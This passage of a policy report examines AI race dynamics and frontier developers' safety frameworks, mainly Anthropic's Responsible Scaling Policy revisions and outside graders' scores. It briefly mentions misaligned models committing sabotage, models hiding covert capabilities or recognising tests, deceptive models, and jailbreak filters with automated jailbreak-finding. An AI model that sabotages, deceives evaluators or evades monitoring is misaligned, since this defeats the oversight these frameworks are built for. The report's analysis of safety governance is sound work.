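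If the danger is low, two competing firms race. If it is high enough, racing by both can't last because each would gain by holding back, and they can settle into advancing no faster than safety knowledge, even if no government forces them to. At levels of danger in between, they may either keep racing or keep holding back, depending on what each expects of the other. Better safety research makes restraint easier but never rules out a race. The firms care only about their own profits, so the risk of a disaster that killed many people but left the industry intact would restrain them much less.

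Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so breaking an understanding becomes more tempting. This doesn't contradict the 2013 finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once. They can use information to decide how many precautions to drop, but not to detect and respond to a rival that speeds up.

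Models differ on whether one company's restraint would spread. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one company credibly commits to caution, its rivals slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only if the prize is large compared with what they would keep anyway, and they speed up if it is smaller. Even when rivals slow down, one company's restraint reduces the risk far less than a rule that binds every company.

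Competition doesn't always make companies hurry. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may launch too early when being first brings an advantage, but may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

All of this is theory, and we have little direct evidence of how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a simple game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In each round, two players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised that player's risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

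The results didn't support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players took about as many unsafe steps when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. An exploratory analysis found that people copied their opponents. When a player was level and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent's last move had been unsafe. The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless. This effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment tests rivalry and imitation but not what happens when one player's risk can harm others.

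### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but he thinks a careful company can also start a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes three ways this could work. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Anthropic's responsible practices attract talented people, so rivals have to match those practices. Detailed public accounts of the risks help society oversee the whole industry.

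Amodei's evidence comes from recruiting. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he says that many joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He says that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in it "almost without fail", and that something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

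In effect, Amodei disputes the 2013 model's assumption that precautions only slow a team down. To illustrate the possible benefit, this report extends the model by supposing that better recruitment and customers' trust win back half of the speed lost to safety. A second team that trails by 0.2 would then have to cut its safety level by 0.4 to overtake. At enmity of 0.5, the leader could maintain a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the probability of disaster would fall from 0.6 to 0.2.

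Amodei's recruiting story is plausible, but he is an interested party and names no practice or company. A rival may also be interested in a practice without adopting it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz likes the dynamic but suspects that it exaggerates how much candidates care. People who want to work at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they have a reason to praise its practices, and other companies may get a false impression of what matters in recruiting. Recruiting pressure also seems best suited to practices that a company can adopt without losing much time. A rival might copy a new safety test to attract researchers, but it would have less reason to copy a six-month delay.

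Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic, by building frontier models to set an example, encourages others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think the safety gains justify encouraging the race. Karpf adds that Anthropic is currently leading the race it warns about.

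Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". But he says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so sets it back, but says it doesn't always.

Amodei also says that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't in front, though less powerfully, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead. Whether Anthropic should lead then depends on whether the extra influence is worth more than the time lost by speeding up everyone else. Neither of them has measured the extra influence or the lost time.

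## What do companies' safety frameworks commit them to?

Companies write safety frameworks to settle what they will do when a model becomes dangerous, so that they decide before a launch date or a rival's new product can influence the decision. Anthropic built its first framework, in 2023, on what it calls "if-then" commitments, which required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability. How much such a commitment restrains a company depends on who judges whether the model has passed that level, how precisely the commitment describes the safeguards, and how easily the company can rewrite it.

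### The parts of a framework

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the most closely documented example, took effect on 8 July and covers four dangers. For each, Anthropic describes a capability threshold that calls for stronger protection, then separately lists what it plans to do on its own and what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
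|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current protections, or improve them | A strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes catastrophe by individuals or small teams significantly more likely |
| A model replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply those protections to more uses, and brief policymakers on the threats | The same argument, strong enough to cover well-funded and well-staffed attackers |
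| Misaligned models in positions where they could commit serious sabotage | Publish an assessment of the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that AI systems will not irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later catastrophe |
| Models that automate research, or dramatically speed it up | Security research, monitoring of all critical AI development, alignment tests and externally reviewed reports | A strong argument that covers states, malicious insiders (including the chief executive) and the models themselves |

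The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, the danger that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

Anthropic asks for "a strong argument" instead of naming the tests or scores that would show that a model has crossed a threshold. It says it can't give such detail in advance while AI is developing so fast. It also acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good argument may be very different from another's.

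Anthropic's specialists draft the risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether it is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or release. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. They need approval from both bodies only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the marginal risk argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous.

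Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. It can remove sensitive passages but must disclose any removals, and at least 200 employees get the full text. Anthropic must get an outside review if the trust requests one, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits too much for readers to meaningfully judge its conclusions.

Anthropic can easily change its Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company can publish the new version on the day it takes effect.

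### From a biology test to a release

Suppose Anthropic needs to know whether a new model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon. Quick tests of biological knowledge no longer settle this. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said its models now pass most of these tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low. But a good score doesn't show that a beginner could succeed in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

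Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and says it has applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution whenever a model has fallen into it. It first activated them in May 2025 as ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Separate AI systems called classifiers read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic's plans from October 2024 also described a cheaper model that scans conversations afterwards and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. Vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways past the filters, known as jailbreaks, and guards the model's weights against theft.

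Anthropic can release the model if the Responsible Scaling Officer accepts the assessment. If the model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must also publish an analysis of the new model's risks. No score automatically forbids a release. Anthropic says it will maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3, so releasing such a model without them would break its stated plan. But if its practice departs from what a risk report describes, the policy lets Anthropic track and report the change instead of stopping.

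That duty to report has already exposed one failure. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. It raised its rating of the risk from known weapons, though still no higher than "low". An if-then rule would not have prevented the gap, because Anthropic believed the safeguard was in place.

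Anthropic changed its threshold for new weapons in May. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped an expert-backed team make weapons that could do damage "far beyond" COVID-19. Now the damage only has to be comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but the model has to do work that would otherwise require a well-funded team to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The damage condition is easier to meet than before, but the ability condition is probably harder, so a model could cross one version of the threshold and not the other.

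### What other companies cover

The table compares Anthropic's policy with frameworks that four other developers published in 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so each entry describes only the version named.

| Company and version | Risks covered | What happens at a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, misalignment, automated research | Planned safeguards, published risk analysis, and delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
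| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | "High" ability requires sufficient safeguards before release, and "Critical" ability requires them during development too |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3 (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | A review of the case for safety before release, with stronger security recommended at higher levels |
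| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | "High" risk blocks release, and "critical" risk stops development, until Meta has reduced the risk |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Malicious use, loss of control | Numerical targets, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests |

Outsiders can check a numerical target more easily than "a strong argument", but the number has to be sensible. xAI's target on a test of honesty was a lying rate below 50%, so a model that lied in 49% of cases would have met it.

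At the end of 2025, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had published no comparable framework. All three release open-weight models, which they can't recall.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 19 September 2023, made a much stronger promise than the current policy does. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safety and security measures kept the risks below acceptable levels.

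Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models and protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the dangers. It also set precise rules for testing, including a three-month interval between rounds and a buffer large enough that a model would still fall short of the threshold after a sixfold scale-up.

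After a year, Anthropic admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late and changed the tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses created more than minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance.

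Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated 15 October 2024, made testing more flexible. It extended the testing interval to six months and replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It downgraded the threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help to a "checkpoint", which prompted more testing instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. The policy still committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

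In version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In version 2.2, of 14 May 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that a widely shared jailbreak was a more likely route to a biological weapon than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month it first put ASL-3 into effect.

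In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold for automated research in its safety policy, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, on 24 February, it replaced the whole policy.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework no longer includes the general promise to pause. Anthropic moved the most demanding safeguards into its recommendations for the industry and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For itself, it adopted public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, regular risk reports, and a short appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

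Four revisions followed within five months:

- Version 3.1 (2 April) clarified that doubling the rate of AI progress means faster improvement in AI's overall capabilities, not more productive researchers. It also made clear that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks it should, even if the policy doesn't require it.
- Version 3.2 (29 April) let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports and gave it the power to approve the reviewers.
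- Version 3.3 (26 May) rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and adjusted the rules for analysing individual models between reports.
- Version 3.4 (8 July) revised the automated-research threshold again and restricted the fully unredacted risk reports to a group of at least 200 employees, where previously all regular-clearance staff had received them. It also let each report describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, required Anthropic to disclose redactions, and allowed it to divide an outside review among several reviewers.

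Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026 and still lists version 3.4 as the latest.

### Goals and reports in place of a promise

Anthropic says the roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments", but it grades itself on them publicly and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't achieve it. The results so far are mixed. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one clear success, an automated system for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic compared the system with the outsiders it pays to attack its biological-weapons filters, using eight questions and three generations of filter. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests ran for weeks or months.

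Anthropic changed other goals too. It postponed the first phase of a study of extreme security from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the staff for more immediate security work. It has since built a prototype, but did not focus on the matching physical security. In October it retired its main alignment goal, which concerned keeping Claude's behaviour in line with its published principles for the model. It had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less than planned. It had also stopped routinely checking its training data against those principles, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic published these reasons, and they are sensible. But a missed roadmap goal only requires an explanation, whereas under the old policy a missing safeguard could in principle stop a launch.

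The risk reports contain detailed arguments as well as test scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, including that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It then lists reasons the claims could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to a news item on the brokerage site Webull, it did so because it was less certain after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still have supported "very low".

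The nonprofit METR, which evaluates frontier models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the section didn't adequately support the claim that this risk was very low. Anthropic could publish the report anyway, because the policy lets a reviewer comment publicly but not block publication.

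### When Anthropic still promises to delay

The remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A of the policy. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help make biological weapons doesn't trigger them. Anthropic sets out three situations:

- **Anthropic in the lead.** Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
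- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has developed, or will soon develop, a highly capable frontier model can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it can.
- **General upleveling.** Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could introduce at a similar or lower cost or effort. It will make a significant effort to match or exceed that standard, but won't necessarily delay anything.

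Anthropic therefore makes no promise to delay if a rival is close behind and careless, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a close rival is what drives a leader to cut its precautions. Anthropic also makes no promise if it can't tell how close or careful its rivals are, which it concedes will often be the case. Its promise to delay applies when it is in the lead, but a long delay uses up that lead, so the duty to wait can end before anyone has contained the risk.

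Other developers have made their precautions depend on competitors in different ways. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if it could rigorously confirm that another developer had released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It could do so only if the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it had to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

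Google DeepMind's wording is vaguer. In February 2025 the company presented certain measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The thresholds in Meta's February 2025 framework depended on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so the same model would presumably count as less dangerous once a rival had released something similar.

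OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's when the company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. In that case, OpenAI's normal safeguards still apply, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay. However, Anthropic also describes situations in which competitors' behaviour would require it to be more cautious, while OpenAI's clause only allows it to become less cautious.

### A threshold crossed by forecast

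The definition of "highly capable" began to matter in practice in autumn 2026. Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, AI's automation of research is plausibly a large part of the cause, and the trend seems likely to speed up progress even more.

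Doubling the rate of AI progress means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much compute each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Each year's gain multiplies the last, so a developer moving at twice the rate would gain 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year.

In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2 and was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR read the private version of the report and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 gives a gain of about 76-fold and a factor of 2 gives 81-fold, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates. METR's *Review of the "Risks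 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share sale that it had now met the threshold. Zinner quotes Anthropic as saying it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current ones. In a system card dated the day before, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the threshold's definition allows for expectations. Forecasts also make sense for this danger, since a benchmark shows an acceleration only after the research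 behind it has happened.

But outsiders can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. The material METR couldn't share included Anthropic's forecasts for future models.

Crossing the threshold probably doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. OpenAI and Google have models of similar strength, so Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor will soon reach the same point. It would also need strong evidence that every such competitor could contain catastrophic risk, and no developer has shown that it can. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications". One measure it planned for this stage, comprehensive monitoring of its own AI development, has a target date of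 1 January 2027, seven weeks after the filing.

### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise?

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, and Holden Karnofsky, who works on its safety policy, have defended the change by arguing that one company stopping does little if its rivals continue, and that rigid rules distorted safety work. Anthropic adds in the policy that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen".

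Anthropic's argument is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If a rival already sells a model that helps people make a weapon, withholding a similar one protects few people. But if a developer loses control of its own model, the harm is just as great even if a rival is careless too. Appendix A nevertheless ties the company's promises to automated research, where loss of control is one of the main worries.

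There is good evidence that rigid rules distorted safety work. Anthropic found that testing every three months forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. That was a reason to change the schedule, and Anthropic did so in October 2024 by extending the interval. Its promise to pause remained in place for another 16 months.

Anthropic's best argument is that it might have been unable to keep the promise. It cites a RAND report which found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If Anthropic had needed such security before training its next model, it might have had to stop for years. It could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose. Instead it announced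 the change openly, which was more honest than pretending to comply.

Critics reply that a promise to stop is most valuable when a company would lose a lot by stopping. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the new policy contains "almost no meaningful commitments" about releases. He writes that Anthropic promises to make a good argument but decides for itself what counts as one. He still sees some value in the regular risk reports, the roadmap, and the requirement that several people and bodies approve big advances in capability.

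The old promise was weaker than this criticism may suggest. Anthropic judged its own compliance under that policy too, and a footnote in the 2024 and 2025 versions let it lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protection. The board could also rewrite the policy, as it did in February 2026. Still, going ahead without safeguards would have been embarrassing, because Anthropic would have had to break its word, invoke the exception or publicly change the rule. Anthropic credits the old policy with forcing it to develop better filters, because staff had to treat safeguards as launch requirements. The roadmap is supposed to create the same pressure, but nothing in the new policy stops a launch if Anthropic misses a goal.

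In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that a company whose model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic did revise its automated-research threshold in July, to clarify that the threshold doesn't apply if AI merely keeps progress from slowing down. But four months later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, when it could have revised the definition again.

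Anthropic has also shown that it will hold back without an explicit promise to do so. On 30 November, it announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei calls the company's recent steps voluntary and unilateral. He writes that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he names no test result that would lead it to that conclusion. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can end it whenever it judges that its safeguards are good enough.

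## How good are the frameworks, and do companies keep their promises?

Anthropic published the first safety framework and has explained changes to it in unusual detail. Outside graders still give Anthropic low marks, and most other companies much lower ones.

### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, has done the closest reading of the frameworks. Its 2025 paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues), scored the twelve companies that had published a framework after the Seoul summit. Its criteria come from an earlier paper that adapts risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation to AI. The researchers knew this standard was well above current practice, but regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries.

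The 65 criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total. On each criterion, a company gets a score between 0% (no mention) and 100% (exemplary), and a commitment worded "we will" earns more than one worded "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency. They published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a company can see the basis for any score it disputes.

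| Company | Overall | Governance | Safeguards | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
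| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that matches the best of the twelve companies on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, probably because banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal audits that AI companies could copy now. Even the imaginary company gets only 39% for analysing risks, where good methods may not exist yet.

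The 54% may overstate what a frontier developer could easily promise. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers, and a company with weaker models can make strict promises more easily. G42, an Emirati company, scored 90% for its risk committee and 90% for its commitment to outside audits. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

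Companies did worst at looking for risks they hadn't already listed. Nine of the twelve scored zero, and none scored above 10%. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. SaferAI wanted safeguards that companies would have ready, but they mostly described research they hoped to do.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A usable definition needs both a size of harm and a probability. xAI described the harm as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI described it as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither said how likely such a disaster would have to be for the company to stop. Without a probability, an outsider can't show that a company has exceeded its own limit until the disaster happens.

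SaferAI graded only what companies wrote, so a careless company with a long document could score higher than a careful one with a short document. The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the promise to pause.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, grades companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, counting an A as 4.0 and a C as 2.0, then averaged the six areas.

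| Company | Score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The index is slightly inconsistent about these grades. In its summary of findings, no company gets above a C- for existential safety, but the highest grade in the scorecard is a D+. OpenAI gets a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text, because its score is 0.02 short of the boundary between the two.

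"Existential safety" here means being ready for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers considered each company's strategy, its monitoring of models used internally, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. They found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three, which did better than the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. That finding seems harsh on Anthropic, which publishes a safety roadmap and detailed arguments about misalignment. One reviewer's description of its plan as "sensible but entirely inadequate" is probably fairer.

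Another reviewer objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention". Detection is still useful, because a developer that discovers its model is deceptive can withhold or retrain it. But the developer has to discover the problem before the model does serious harm, and be willing to accept the delay.

### How far to trust the graders

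The institute depends mainly on what companies choose to publish and can't verify most of it. It also sent each company a survey. The five that answered, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, took the top five places. Answering may have improved their grades, or careful companies may be more willing to answer.

Reviewers could weight each indicator as they liked, which let them ignore trivial ones. But because they chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, nobody else can reproduce the result. The 0.01 difference between Z.ai and Alibaba is not meaningful.

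The graders also have strong views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says in a comment the institute published that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is a clear counterexample to his claim.

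The indicators reflect some of the institute's opinions. Under information sharing, companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that considers such a ban a mistake could lose marks no matter how careful it is. But these are only two of the 37 indicators.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises open models. Its customers can adjust the models and add their own safety controls. Mistral argues that outsiders can scrutinise open models, while closed companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. It has a point about some indicators, such as the one on whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards through further training. This is very hard to prevent once anyone can download the weights.

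That doesn't explain most of Mistral's result, though. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also release open-weight models, and all three scored higher. Mistral got an F in five areas and a D- in the sixth. Open weights don't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral had published neither.

SaferAI and the institute used very different methods, but both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second. They disagree about the companies in the middle. SaferAI scores Meta slightly above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework is more explicit, but Meta does much worse in the institute's index, which also considers research and conduct. The broad finding that even the top companies fall well short is therefore more reliable than any company's exact rank.

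### Promises to the White House

Researchers have also checked what companies did after making promises to governments. Sixteen companies eventually signed the White House commitments of 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

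OpenAI had published enough to satisfy 25 of the 30 (83%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, satisfied only four (13%). The average was about 53%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. They did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%, but many passed only because they made no models of that kind. Every company kept the promise to report what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them.

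A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. A pass can also overstate how well a company kept a commitment. Wang and colleagues credited Meta with protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

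The commitments were also vague. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on only 76% of the answers before discussing them. They blame much of the disagreement on the wording. It's unclear, for example, how much a company would have to do to "advance privacy." The White House created no way to monitor compliance, so outsiders often can't tell whether a company broke a promise or kept it without documenting it.

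### Promises made in Seoul

The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check, because each company promised to publish a framework. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later rose to twenty. By November 2025, eight of the twenty hadn't published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

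METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six companies without a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). It separately lists IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. All five leading Western developers had published something, so the companies without a framework mostly have less capable models.

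Publishing a safety framework fulfils only part of the commitment. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, examined the original sixteen signatories in February 2025, when the frameworks were due. It concluded that most of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully met the commitment.

The most demanding part is the promise to hold back any model that remains too risky. SaferAI gave no company more than 50% for its policy on halting development. xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all since weakened or abandoned their promises to pause. Those changes are hard to reconcile with the commitments the four companies signed in Seoul, even where the changes followed each company's own rules for revising its framework.

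### A missing model card and vaguer rules

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document similar to a system card. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded the capability thresholds for cyberattacks in xAI's draft framework from February. In August, xAI published its final framework without those thresholds.

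xAI removed this threshold after a model had crossed it, which is when a threshold is supposed to take effect. xAI could argue that the thresholds weren't binding yet because the February document was a draft. xAI also dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in many places, without a clear public justification.

Google DeepMind made some of its rules vaguer too. Its February 2025 framework named three internal councils with a role in governance, while the September version refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The February version also gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research, which the September version replaced with substantial acceleration over "historical rates". Outsiders will find it harder to show that the company has broken these vaguer rules. The September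 version does cover more dangers, including manipulation, and the institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind credit for that.

Anthropic has mostly disclosed its own lapses, such as the late tests in 2024 and the eleven-month gap in its filters. A company that reports its mistakes can look less reliable than one that hides them, so counting known violations is a poor way to compare companies. Companies also have a new legal reason to keep their commitments vague, since California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

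### The comparison with mature industries

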